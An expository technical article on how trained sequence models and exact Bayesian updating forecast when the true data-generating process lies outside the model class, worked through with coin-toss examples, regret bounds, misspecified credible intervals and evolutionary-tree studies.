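# How in-context belief updating by trained sequence models behaves when the true process is outside their training model class

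## What is learned belief updating, and when is the world outside its model class?

A sequence model reads a series of symbols and gives a probability to every symbol that could come next. The best-known sequence models are large language models, whose symbols are tokens (words or pieces of words). Training adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, until the probabilities fit a large body of sequences. The weights usually stay fixed after that, but the model's predictions can still improve as it reads more of a single sequence. Researchers call this in-context learning, and the part already read is the context. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie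 Curie was". Although the prompt doesn't name the task, GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish" as the continuation.

Learned belief updating is in-context learning viewed as a change of belief. Evidence in the context shifts the model's forecasts toward some explanations of the data and away from others. This behavior is usually compared with Bayesian inference, treating the mix of processes that generated the training sequences as the prior. The comparison is clearest when new data come from one of those processes. In practice they often come from a different process, and then it is much less obvious what the model will forecast or what it should forecast.

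### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.2 or 0.8. Each probability is a hypothesis, a complete rule for generating the tosses, and the two hypotheses form the model class. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before any toss, here one half. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed tosses if that hypothesis is true.

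Suppose four tosses give three heads and one tail. This particular sequence has probability 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024 under the 0.8 hypothesis and 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064 under the 0.2 hypothesis. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the posterior. With equal priors, the posterior odds are 16 to 1 in favour of 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds by four and each tail divides them by four, so the posterior depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails.

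To forecast the next toss, a Bayesian averages the two hypotheses' predictions, weighted by the posterior:

$$\tfrac{16}{17}\times 0.8+\tfrac{1}{17}\times 0.2=\tfrac{13}{17}\approx 0.76.$$

This average is the posterior predictive. In general, with $\theta$ running over the hypotheses and $x_{1:n}$ for the context,

$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})=\sum_{\theta}p(x_{n+1}\mid \theta,x_{1:n})\,p(\theta\mid x_{1:n}).$$

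The answer 0.76 happens to be close to the observed frequency of heads, 0.75, but the two are not always close. After four heads in four tosses, the frequency is 1, while the posterior predictive for this model class can never exceed 0.8.

### Why training on log loss produces such forecasts

A neural network can also do the forecasting. Most of the research uses a transformer, a network that takes weighted averages over everything earlier in the sequence and turns the result into probabilities for the next symbol. Each training cycle picks one of the two coins at random, tosses it many times, records the network's forecast before each toss, and adjusts the network's weights to lower the log loss. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. In bits, a forecast of one half always has a loss of 1, and a forecast of 0.8 has a loss of 0.32 if it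 comes true and 2.32 if it does not. The network's input never includes the coin's bias.

Among the training sequences that begin heads, heads, tails, heads, Bayes' rule implies that 16 in every 17 came from the 0.8 coin, so the next toss is heads in 13 cases out of 17. A forecast that matches this frequency has the lowest expected log loss. The result of the Bayesian calculation is, in effect, already in the sampled data, and the network only has to fit it. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) calls such data Bayes-filtered.

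The same argument gives an exact identity. Let $p$ be the posterior predictive and $q$ any other predictor. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{1:n})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{1:n})\big)\right],$$

where every average runs over sequences from the training distribution. The last term contains the KL divergence, the expected extra log loss from predicting with $q$ when outcomes follow $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two forecasts agree. Since the first term on the right does not depend on the network, the posterior predictive is the unique minimizer of the loss on every context that training can produce. After three heads in four tosses, a forecast of one half would cost 0.21 extra bits. A network that simply committed to the likelier coin and forecast 0.8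 would lose only about 0.005, so training has little to gain there from the last bit of accuracy.

The identity describes the best possible network, which a trained network may not match. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) lists two conditions for matching it: some setting of the weights must reproduce the Bayesian forecasts, and training must find that setting. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, expects neither condition to hold exactly for networks used in practice. The approximation can still be very good. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained a two-layer transformer on this pair of coins, and it followed the exact Bayesian predictor (the posterior predictive computed without approximation from the training prior).

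The identity concerns only forecasts, so it doesn't settle whether such a network holds anything like a belief. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) infer a belief from the forecasts. They have the network generate many long continuations of a context, compute the frequency of ones in each, and treat the distribution of those frequencies as the network's implied posterior. For a transformer trained on coins of every bias from 0 to 1 and given a context of 32 tosses containing 5 ones, the implied posterior closely tracked the exact posterior. "Belief" therefore has a usable meaning here even if no part of the network stores a list of hypotheses with their probabilities.

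### Where the account comes from

Ortega and colleagues set out the argument for memory-based meta-learning, in which a network trained on many tasks adapts to a new one by changing only its internal state. Most researchers now encounter this argument in the forms that two papers from late 2021 gave it.

Xie and colleagues applied it to language models, and *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) credits them with the first theoretical framework of this kind for in-context learning. In their setting, every training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. The concept determines the behavior of a hidden Markov model, which moves between unobserved states and emits tokens. A model must infer the concept to predict the document well, and it can make the same inference from a prompt of solved examples. They proved that the top prediction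 becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows, provided the examples separate the right concept from each rival by more than the disturbance from the prompt's unusual format. Small networks trained on such synthetic documents learned in context, and did better with more and longer examples.

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) used the identity to build the prior-data fitted network, or PFN. The user writes a program that generates artificial datasets. This program defines the training prior, which is the probability distribution over the model class that generates the training data. A transformer then learns to predict hidden labels from the rest of each dataset. Given a new dataset, it outputs an approximate posterior predictive in one pass. Statisticians call this amortized inference, because one compute-intensive round of training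 replaces a fresh computation for every dataset. The first PFNs came very close to the exact forecasts of Gaussian processes, a standard family of priors over functions, and in several setups ran more than 200 times faster than existing approximations.

The best-known PFN is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data. *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (Müller, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN did better in 5 seconds than any rival method did after 4 hours of tuning. Its training tables come from randomly generated causal graphs, and real data enter only as context, after training. Real data, such as a hospital's patient records, do not come from that generator, so there is normally some mismatch between the data a PFN was trained on and the data it is used on.

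### Rare processes, missing hypotheses and impossible contexts

A process can be rare in training and still belong to the model class. Suppose one training sequence in a thousand comes from the 0.8 coin and the rest come from the 0.2 coin. The prior odds are then 999 to 1 against the 0.8 coin. Seeing five more heads than tails multiplies the odds in its favour by 4⁵ = 1024, which makes the two coins about equally likely. Over a sequence of any length, the unfavourable prior adds at most log₂ 1000, about 10 bits, to the cumulative log loss relative to a forecaster who knew the coin from the start. This is a special case of a bound that Ortega and colleagues give for any hypothesis with positive prior probability.

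Misspecification is a different problem, in which the true process matches no hypothesis in the model class. For example, a machine might produce heads, tails, heads, tails without end. Both coins give every finite string of tosses a positive probability, so Bayes' rule still gives a posterior at each step. After an even number of tosses, the odds are level and the forecast is one half. After an odd number, there is one surplus head, the odds are 4 to 1, and the forecast for heads is 0.68, although the next toss is certain to be tails. The average log loss is 1.32 bits per toss. Regret is log loss beyond that of a stated reference predictor. Against a constant forecast of one half, it is 0.32 bits per toss, and it does not shrink as the sequence grows, because neither hypothesis lets one toss depend on the previous one. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) explains that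 the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate in models with finitely many parameters, whereas more data generally do not correct an error in the model.

A process can be absent from the training set and still be inside the model class. A network trained on coins with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1 will be given biases that no training coin had exactly, but training coins with similar biases behave almost identically. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, therefore call a task "substantially" novel only if it requires behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the training mixture. They add that this is hard to judge for the largest language models, whose training distribution nobody can write down.

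The third possibility is a context with probability zero. If one of the two coins is instead two-headed and the other two-tailed, the context "heads, tails" is impossible under both hypotheses. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero, so the posterior is undefined and there is no Bayesian forecast to compare with the network's. Such a context lies outside the support, the set of contexts that the training distribution can produce, and it carries no weight in the training loss. Müller and colleagues' proof that an optimal PFN equals the posterior predictive therefore covers only contexts with positive probability. The network will still output a forecast, determined by its architecture and the course of its training.

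Xie and colleagues' theorem does not fit neatly into these cases. It assumes that the prompt's concept belongs to the training family and that the prompt has positive probability under it. But a prompt that jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name is unlikely under any training concept. The theorem therefore allows some mismatch in how the examples are joined, but none in the concept itself.

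For a trained network, there is also little practical difference between a very improbable sequence and an impossible one. If a network trained on the 0.2 and 0.8 coins is given 100 tosses of a fair coin, exactly 50 heads would be unremarkable, but a sequence with that count turns up in training only about once in 60 billion. The exact Bayesian forecast exists for such a sequence, but training will almost certainly never have tested the network against it. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, make the general point that a network can't distinguish a likelihood very close to zero from one of exactly zero, since neither sort of context is typically in its training data. Contexts longer than those in training can have the same effect. TabPFN's first version was trained on datasets of up to about a thousand rows, and Nagler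 sees no reason why its forecasts on larger ones should correspond to any prior, although they do keep improving.

A network may therefore forecast badly on misspecified data either because exact Bayesian updating would make the same error or because the network departs from exact updating when its context no longer resembles the training data. The research note *Non-identifiable behaviour of meta-learned Bayesian inference* raises this as an open question, because implicit Bayesian inference roughly means matching exact inference on data consistent with the training mixture, which does not determine how the network behaves on other prompts.

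### Overconfidence, inconsistency and incoherence

Forecasts can fail in several ways under mismatch, and evidence for one failure is often weak evidence for another.

A model is overconfident when its stated uncertainty is smaller than its actual errors. A common test is whether 95% intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time across many repetitions. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (2026) reports such a test with 500 simulated repetitions and deliberately misspecified predictors. The uncertainty was too small or too large depending on the sign of one term in the predictor, even though the predictor could match the location of the data in both cases. A wrong model can therefore cause underconfidence as well as overconfidence. One proposed remedy for overconfidence is a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power, usually below one,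 so that evidence counts for less.

Forecasts are inconsistent for a target if they fail to converge to it as data grow. If the coin's real bias is 0.7, the best-in-class hypothesis, meaning the one with the smallest KL divergence from the true process, is 0.8. Exact updating converges to 0.8, so its forecasts are consistent for the best-in-class hypothesis but inconsistent for the truth. The practical harm may be small. In this example, forecasting 0.8 instead of 0.7 increases expected log loss by 0.04 bits per toss.

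Successive forecasts are incoherent if no single prior and likelihood could have produced them all. When the order of the data carries no information, as with coin tosses, we can check for incoherence using the martingale property, which requires the expected forecast after one more observation to equal the present forecast. In the running example, the present forecast is 13/17. Another head would raise it to 0.791 and a tail would lower it to 0.68. Weighted by the probabilities of a head and a tail, 13/17 and 4/17, these average to 13/17, as the property requires.

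The check does not compare forecasts with the real process, so the exact Bayesian predictor passes it despite forecasting the alternating machine badly, and a network could fail it while forecasting well. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found violations in language models and concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian. This finding concerns coherence and would stand even if the models' forecasts were accurate. In a much smaller trial on a PFN, Müller and colleagues fed the network its own sampled predictions as new data. The spread of its forecasts shrank slightly over the first few steps and then levelled off. They read the early shrinkage as a violation of the martingale property, but the shrinkage alone is no evidence of incoherence, because the property fixes only the average forecast, and an exact Bayesian predictor's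 spread also narrows or stays level on average as it conditions on its own samples. In the running example, the variance of the predicted toss (heads counted as 1, tails as 0) goes from 0.180 to an average of 0.178 after one more toss.

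## What does exact Bayesian updating do when none of its hypotheses is true?

Bayes' rule only moves probability among the hypotheses in the model class, so the posterior cannot converge to a true process outside it. As data accumulate, the posterior usually concentrates on the best-in-class hypothesis, as in the earlier example of a coin whose real bias is 0.7.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved an early version of this result, showing that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of hypotheses called the asymptotic carrier, which may hold more than one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to much larger model classes, including ones that finitely many parameters cannot describe, and worked out how fast the posterior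 concentrates.

### Why the closest hypothesis wins

Take two hypotheses, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and independent observations $x_1,\dots,x_n$. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{p(\theta_1\mid x_{1:n})}{p(\theta_2\mid x_{1:n})}=\log\frac{p(\theta_1)}{p(\theta_2)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x_i\mid\theta_1)}{p(x_i\mid\theta_2)}.$$

Each observation adds its own log-likelihood ratio to the log-odds. By the law of large numbers, the average of these ratios approaches its expectation under the true process $P$, and that expectation is a difference between two KL divergences:

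$$\mathbb{E}_P\left[\log\frac{p(x\mid\theta_1)}{p(x\mid\theta_2)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\theta_2)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\theta_1).$$

If $\theta_1$ is closer to the truth, the right-hand side is a positive constant, so the log-odds grow in proportion to $n$ and the odds grow exponentially. The prior contributes a fixed amount, which matters less as $n$ grows. Neither hypothesis has to be true for this to hold, since a true hypothesis is just one whose divergence is zero.

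That is essentially the whole proof for a finite class with a single closest hypothesis. Infinite classes need more care because some of their infinitely many poor hypotheses will fit any given dataset by luck. Kleijn and van der Vaart's conditions are, roughly, that the best-in-class hypothesis has finite divergence, that the prior puts enough probability close to it, and that the class is not too complex. Outside such conditions, exact updating can miss even the best-in-class hypothesis. Grünwald and Langford found this in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, as did Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*.

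Sequence models rarely see independent observations. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, proved a similar concentration result for data with complicated dependence, using a long-run divergence per unit of time in place of the divergence per observation. The proof requires conditions that involve the true process as well as the prior. Shalizi found no way to guarantee convergence from conditions on the prior alone.

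Shalizi's running example is a process that emits zeros and ones, with the ones always in blocks of even length. The model class contains Markov chains of every finite order, in which the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of recent symbols. None of them matches the process, because once a run of ones fills a chain's memory, that memory no longer shows whether the run is odd or even, and so whether another one must follow. Chains with longer memories can forecast almost as well as the true process, and the gap shrinks toward zero as memory grows, so the class has no single best member. With a suitable prior, the posterior probability of any fixed order goes to zero as probability shifts to chains with longer memories.

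A false hypothesis can also be right about the quantity of interest. Suppose a statistician fits a curve to noisy measurements and wrongly assumes that the errors are normally distributed. Every hypothesis is then false, because each one includes the wrong error distribution. Kleijn and van der Vaart showed that the posterior can still concentrate on the true curve, provided the class contains the curve, the errors average zero and very large errors are rare enough. If the statistician instead assumes Laplace errors, a distribution with a sharp peak and heavier tails, the posterior targets the curve that leaves errors with a median of zero, and the requirement on large errors is no longer needed. Whether converging to a false hypothesis is a problem therefore depends on which features of the data the class gets wrong.

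### A forecast that gets worse with more data

Exact Bayesian updating can make forecasts worse when the best hypothesis in the class predicts less accurately than the prior-weighted average of all the hypotheses. In their 2024 paper on generalization, Müller and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and two hypotheses, that heads has probability 0.3 or 0.6, with equal priors. The losses below are in nats, which use natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits).

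A head changes the log-odds in favor of 0.6 by $\ln(0.6/0.3)=0.693$, and a tail changes them by $\ln(0.4/0.7)=-0.560$. On a fair coin the average change is

$$\tfrac12(0.693)+\tfrac12(-0.560)\approx 0.067\text{ nats per toss}.$$

Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two hypotheses are that it lands heads with probability 0.6 or 0.3. The 0.6 hypothesis has a KL divergence of 0.020 nats from the fair coin, and the 0.3 hypothesis has one of 0.087. With equal priors, this difference means that after 50 heads in 100 tosses the odds are about 790 to 1 in favor of 0.6, and the forecast probability of heads is 0.5996.

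Before any tosses, the forecast is the plain average of the two hypotheses, 0.45. Its regret against a forecaster who knows the coin is fair is 0.005 nats per toss. The limiting forecast, 0.6, has a regret of 0.020, four times as much. Collecting data has made the forecast worse while moving almost all the posterior probability onto a false hypothesis.

A posterior with probability 2/3 on the 0.6 hypothesis and 1/3 on the other would forecast perfectly, because its averaged forecast is exactly 0.5. A single head produces this posterior, but later tosses move the weights away from these values. Bayes' rule updates the weights as probabilities that each hypothesis is true, and does not adjust them to make the averaged forecast accurate.

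Müller and colleagues plot the forecast averaged over all possible toss outcomes. This average stays fairly close to 0.5 for a while before it moves toward 0.6, which gives a somewhat flattering picture, because forecasts that are too high cancel forecasts that are too low. The expected loss has no such cancellation. Working out both quantities exactly for the same coin gives:

| Tosses seen | Average forecast of heads | Average regret on the next toss (nats) |
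|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.024 |
| limit | 0.60 | 0.020 |

After ten tosses the average forecast is closer to the truth than at the start, but the regret has more than tripled. The regret then rises above its limit, because in about 14% of runs the 0.3 hypothesis still has the highest posterior probability after 100 tosses, and forecasts close to 0.3 have high regret.

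Exact updating therefore may not use a good mixture even when one is available. Müller and colleagues show the same thing with functions. Each of their hypotheses is a function with one step, up or down, plus noise, and the data come from a function that steps up and later down again. An equal mixture of two one-step functions would have exactly the right average everywhere. The exact posterior gives those two functions very little weight, because each predicts one part of the data very badly, and the posterior's forecast is much too flat. More data do not help, because they also add more points that each function gets wrong.

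### Near-certainty from a tie

Now let the two hypotheses be 1/3 and 2/3, with the coin still fair. Both have the same divergence from the truth, so the expected log-likelihood ratio is zero. Even so, the posterior does not stay near one half for each.

The posterior keeps wandering between the two hypotheses. Every head adds $\ln 2$ to the log-odds for 2/3 against 1/3 and every tail subtracts $\ln 2$, so the log-odds follow a random walk. If there have been $s$ more heads than tails, the odds are $2^s$ to 1. The typical size of $s$ grows like the square root of the number of tosses. After 100 tosses it is about 10, which gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. A posterior above 99% requires a surplus of at least 7, or 8 when the number of tosses is even. About 48% of runs have more than 99% on one of the two hypotheses after 100 tosses, and about 94% do after 10,000.

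The initial forecast of one half was perfect, but a forecast near 1/3 or 2/3 has a regret of 0.059 nats per toss. The posterior also never settles on one hypothesis, because a random walk of this kind returns to zero infinitely often. Given enough time, every run will swing from near-certainty in one hypothesis to near-certainty in the other. Berk also noted that the posterior need not converge, in any sense, when the asymptotic carrier has several members.

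Each of these posteriors is still correct under the assumption that one of the hypotheses in the model class is true. If the coin had to have a bias of 1/3 or 2/3, a surplus of eight heads would be very strong evidence for 2/3. A fair coin produces such surpluses by chance, but the class doesn't include a fair coin. A tie between hypotheses doesn't always lead to extreme odds, though. The 0.2 and 0.8 coins also tie on the alternating machine, but the odds between them never exceed 4 to 1.

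Kleijn and van der Vaart call their own example of a tie, with normal distributions on either side of the true one, "somewhat artificial". Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, argue instead that rival scientific models are often all wrong by nearly the same amount. One of their examples shows that the posterior can strongly favor the worse hypothesis even without an exact tie. In it, the coin is fair and the two hypotheses put the probability of heads at 0.42 and 0.6. The posterior must eventually concentrate on 0.42, which is closer to the truth. But after 1,000 tosses, the worse hypothesis has a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of datasets. The rate of this error stays above 1% for every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses.

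This happens because the log-odds drift toward 0.42 by an average of only 0.007 nats per toss, while a single toss moves them about 0.36 nats in one direction or the other. The drift grows with $n$ and the noise with $\sqrt n$, so they become equal at around 2,400 tosses. Before then, chance often determines which hypothesis looks certain. Yang and Zhu add that this false confidence occurs only when the hypotheses err in opposite directions. When they compared 0.4 with 0.42, the better hypothesis dominated without it.

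### Evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu were trying to explain why Bayesian methods for inferring evolutionary trees from aligned genetic sequences give nearly every result a posterior close to 100%. The first such analysis covered five species of great apes, using 739 positions from 11 genes, and gave its preferred tree a posterior of 0.9999. Many researchers now print the posterior for a branch only when it is below 100%. Some of these posteriors must be wrong, because different evolutionary models or different choices of species can produce conflicting trees from the same data, each with very high support.

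In one simulation, Yang and Zhu generated sequences for four species that all split from one another at the same moment. Their analysis allowed only the three trees in which the species split in pairs, so none was right and none was closer than the others. It also wrongly assumed that every position in the sequence evolves at the same rate. One of the three trees had a posterior above 99% in 8% of datasets with the shortest sequences and in 97% of those with the longest.

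In a second simulation, one candidate tree was correct, but the branch that distinguished it was very short and the evolutionary model was still wrong. With sequences of 1,000 positions, a wrong tree received more than 99% posterior probability in 3.8% of datasets. With 10,000 positions the rate rose to 16.6%, so sequencing ten times as much DNA could make a biologist more likely to be confidently wrong. The rate was still 9.7% with 100,000 positions, and the error disappeared from the 1,000 simulated datasets only at a million.

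The simulations show that misspecification can produce the puzzle. It is less certain that it does so in real analyses, because nobody knows the true trees or how far the models are from the truth. Yang and Zhu discuss another explanation, that positions in a sequence do not evolve independently, so the data hold less information than the models assume. They doubt it because it predicts the worst problems in protein-coding genes, while the most extreme posteriors tend to come from noncoding DNA. Even if this explanation were right, it would be another case of misspecification.

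Adding a simultaneous split to the candidates resolves the first simulation's paradox, just as adding a fair coin would settle the tie, so one could blame the user for leaving out the truth. Yang and Zhu object that simultaneous splits may be biologically implausible and that including them makes the results depend heavily on the prior. They also don't think it desirable for an inference method to be so sensitive to its model.

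### Intervals with the right center and the wrong width

Many model classes have a continuous parameter, such as the mean of a distribution, and a single best-fitting value. The posterior then settles around that value, but its width may not match the actual uncertainty about it.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes the posterior when the model is correct, smooth, and has finitely many parameters. With enough data, the posterior is approximately normal and centered on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the data most probable. The posterior's width matches how much that estimate varies between datasets, so a 95% credible interval, which holds 95% of the posterior, covers the true value in about 95% of datasets.

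Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved what remains of this when the model is wrong. The posterior is still approximately normal with the same center, and it shrinks toward the best-in-class value $\theta^*$. But two variances that agree in a correct model now come apart:

$$\text{posterior variance}\approx\frac{V^{-1}}{n},\qquad\text{actual variance of the estimate}\approx\frac{V^{-1}JV^{-1}}{n}.$$

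Here $V$ is the curvature of the KL divergence at $\theta^*$, and $J$ is the variance, under the true process, of the slope of the log-likelihood at $\theta^*$. Statisticians call the second expression the sandwich covariance. If the model is correct, $V=J$ and the two variances are equal, but they need not be equal if the model is wrong.

Their example is a normal distribution with unknown mean, where the model assumes a variance of 1. If the real variance is 4, then $V=1$ and $J=4$. With 100 observations, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the sample mean has a standard deviation of 0.2. The 95% interval extends 0.196 to either side of the estimate, which is only 0.98 standard deviations of the sample mean, so it covers the true mean in about 67% of datasets.

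This posterior converges to the correct mean but is overconfident throughout. Its coverage is still about 67% after a million observations, because the interval and the error shrink at the same rate. A 95% forecast interval for the next observation also has about 67% coverage, but its width does not shrink to zero as data accumulate.

If the true variance were 1/4, the interval for the mean would contain the true mean in more than 99.9% of datasets. Kleijn and van der Vaart point out that coverage can be arbitrarily close to 0 or to 1, depending on the true distribution. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) finds that coverage depends on the true distribution in the same way in models with several layers of parameters. *Variational bagging* (2025) starts from the conclusion that standard credible sets should not be expected to have valid coverage when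 the model is wrong.

Ignoring dependence between observations has similar effects. Suppose the class contains every possible bias of a coin, and a clerk writes each toss down twice. The estimated bias is as accurate as it would be without the duplicates, but the posterior is computed as if there had been twice as many tosses, so its 95% interval covers the true bias in only about 83% of datasets. The alternating machine has the opposite effect. After an even number of tosses, the estimate is always exactly one half, so the interval always covers one half and is much wider than it needs to be. The forecast for the next toss is also one half, even though the outcome is certain, so good coverage for a parameter is weak evidence of good forecasts.

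### A guarantee that needs no true hypothesis

Exact Bayesian updating keeps one strong guarantee under any amount of misspecification, the bound behind the earlier example of the rare coin. For every hypothesis $\theta$ with positive prior probability, and every sequence $x_{1:n}$,

$$-\log p(x_{1:n})=-\log\sum_{\theta'}p(\theta')\,p(x_{1:n}\mid\theta')\;\le\;-\log p(x_{1:n}\mid\theta)+\log\frac{1}{p(\theta)}.$$

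The left-hand side is the predictor's cumulative log loss, since the probability of a sequence is the product of the successive forecasts. The inequality holds because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. It requires no assumption about the source of the data. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* notes that the reference can even be the hypothesis that turns out best in hindsight.

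For the 0.3 and 0.6 coins, the total loss of exact updating can never exceed that of the better hypothesis by more than $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Over 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, always forecasting 0.6 has an expected regret of 20.4 nats against the true probability of one half, so exact updating has at most 21.1. In the long run, its excess loss over always forecasting 0.6 approaches the full 0.69 nats. This also explains the overshoot in the table. The early forecasts do better than 0.6, so later ones must do worse for the total excess to approach 0.69.

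The bound compares the predictor with its own hypotheses and does not measure how good those hypotheses are. If the best one loses 0.020 nats per toss to the truth, exact updating will also lose that much per toss indefinitely. The model with the wrong variance satisfies the bound, but its forecasts have a long-run regret of about 0.81 nats per observation against the true distribution, and its 95% intervals cover only 67% of observations.

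The bound also limits only the total loss, so it doesn't rule out a run of bad forecasts at some point. The extra loss that a small prior allows can come late, for example if the data begin to favor a low-prior hypothesis only after another has predicted well for a long time.

*Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) points out that a Bayesian mixture never does better over a whole sequence than the single hypothesis that fits that sequence best. The probability the mixture gives the sequence is an average of the hypotheses' probabilities, and an average can't exceed the largest of them. An averaged forecast may beat every hypothesis in expectation on one toss, as 0.45 does for the fair coin, but the mixture can't build up a total lead over the best-fitting hypothesis.

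This matters when a combination of the hypotheses would do much better than any one of them. On the alternating machine, the 0.2 coin and the 0.8 coin each lose 1.32 bits per toss, the same as exact updating. A forecaster who used the 0.8 coin for odd-numbered tosses and the 0.2 coin for even-numbered ones would lose 0.32 bits per toss. The bound does not limit how much worse exact updating can do than this forecaster, because the switching rule is not a hypothesis in the class. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* extends the Bayesian approach by putting the prior on sequences of hypotheses, which makes switching rules part of the class.

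With a continuous parameter, no single value has positive prior probability, so the bound must be modified. For a coin with a uniform prior over all biases, the regret against the best bias in hindsight is at most $\ln(n+1)$, which is 6.9 nats after 1,000 tosses and becomes negligible per toss. Such results depend on the structure of the class. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) covers arbitrary sets of processes, with regret measured in long-run average log loss. It shows that when the true process may lie outside the set, there are sets for which some predictor has zero regret but every Bayesian mixture, whatever its prior, has regret above a large constant.

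## What does training fix about predictions outside the class, and what does it leave open?

Exact Bayesian updating gives a definite forecast for a fair coin even when its only hypotheses are biases of 1/3 and 2/3, but a transformer trained on coins with those two biases may not give the same forecast. Ferenc Huszár's research note *A Research Question: Non-identifiable behaviour of meta-learned Bayesian inference* describes three ways the transformer could respond to tosses of a fair coin. It could follow Bayes' rule and become nearly certain of one false bias. It could do better by forecasting one half, an equal mixture of its two hypotheses. Or it could produce what the note calls "absolute garbage". Huszár argues that training does not determine which of these happens, because a long run of fair tosses is very improbable under the training mixture.

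### How little a long context weighs in the loss

Take a sequence of 256 tosses with exactly 128 heads. Each training coin gives it probability $(2/9)^{128}$, while a fair coin gives it $(1/4)^{128}$. The ratio is

$$\left(\tfrac{9}{8}\right)^{128}\approx e^{15.1},$$

so the sequence is about 3.5 million times less likely under the training mixture than under a fair coin. A fair coin gives an exactly balanced count in 5% of runs of this length. The training mixture gives one in about 70 million sequences. Shorter balanced contexts are common, though. About one training sequence in 13 is balanced after 16 tosses, and about one in 440 after 64.

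Nearly balanced contexts are also rare in training. After 256 tosses, the exact posterior is below 99% for both hypotheses only if heads and tails differ by at most six. A fair coin produces such a context in about a third of runs, but the training coins do so in only one sequence in 4.7 million. Feder and Urbanke trained several of their transformers on 6.4 million sequences, and that many sequences from these two coins would contain one or two such contexts. Longer training would add more of them but would not raise their share of the loss.

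To see what this means for the loss, compare three networks that match exact updating everywhere except after 256 tosses with between 112 and 144 heads. This range covers 96% of fair-coin runs and about one training sequence in 3,000. In this range, the first network also follows exact updating, the second forecasts one half, and the third gives heads a probability of 0.99. On the next toss, their average losses in nats are:

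| Forecast in this range | Extra loss in training | Regret on a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Exact updating | 0 | 0.050 |
| One half | 0.00002 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 for heads | 0.0006 | 1.55 |

The exact Bayesian predictor's training loss on that toss is about 0.64 nats, so even the third network's loss is less than 0.1% higher. Over all 257 tosses, the third network's extra loss averages about two millionths of a nat per toss. But on the fair coin, its regret is 30 times that of the exact Bayesian predictor.

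Training is not equally likely to produce all three networks. The third needs a special rule for one context length. A network that learned to track the surplus of heads from short contexts, where balanced counts are common, could apply the same rule to long ones. It would then follow Bayes' rule on the fair coin, even though the loss on long contexts would have contributed almost nothing to that behavior. In experiments, some trained transformers match exact updating on processes outside their class, as Feder and Urbanke found, and others outperform it.

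In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) call this kind of gap ε-non-identifiability. A property of a distribution $p$ is ε-non-identifiable if some other distribution $q$ lacks the property even though $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\le\varepsilon$. They prove that in-context learning can be such a property in the setting of Xie and colleagues, where an ideal model infers a document's hidden concept from solved examples. For any positive ε and any sufficiently long prompt, some model within ε of the ideal one gives the highest probability to a wrong answer.

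Their proof changes the ideal model only on a few sequences that end in such a prompt, where it alters the two highest probabilities enough to change the top answer. As the prompts grow longer, their probability shrinks toward zero, and the KL divergence shrinks with it. A low loss therefore cannot guarantee in-context learning, but the proof does not show that training would produce one of these altered models, and language models do learn in context.

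### Contexts that training never produces

Bayes' rule still defines a prediction after a long balanced run of tosses, even if few training examples enforce it. It defines no prediction after a context with probability zero, so training has none to enforce there.

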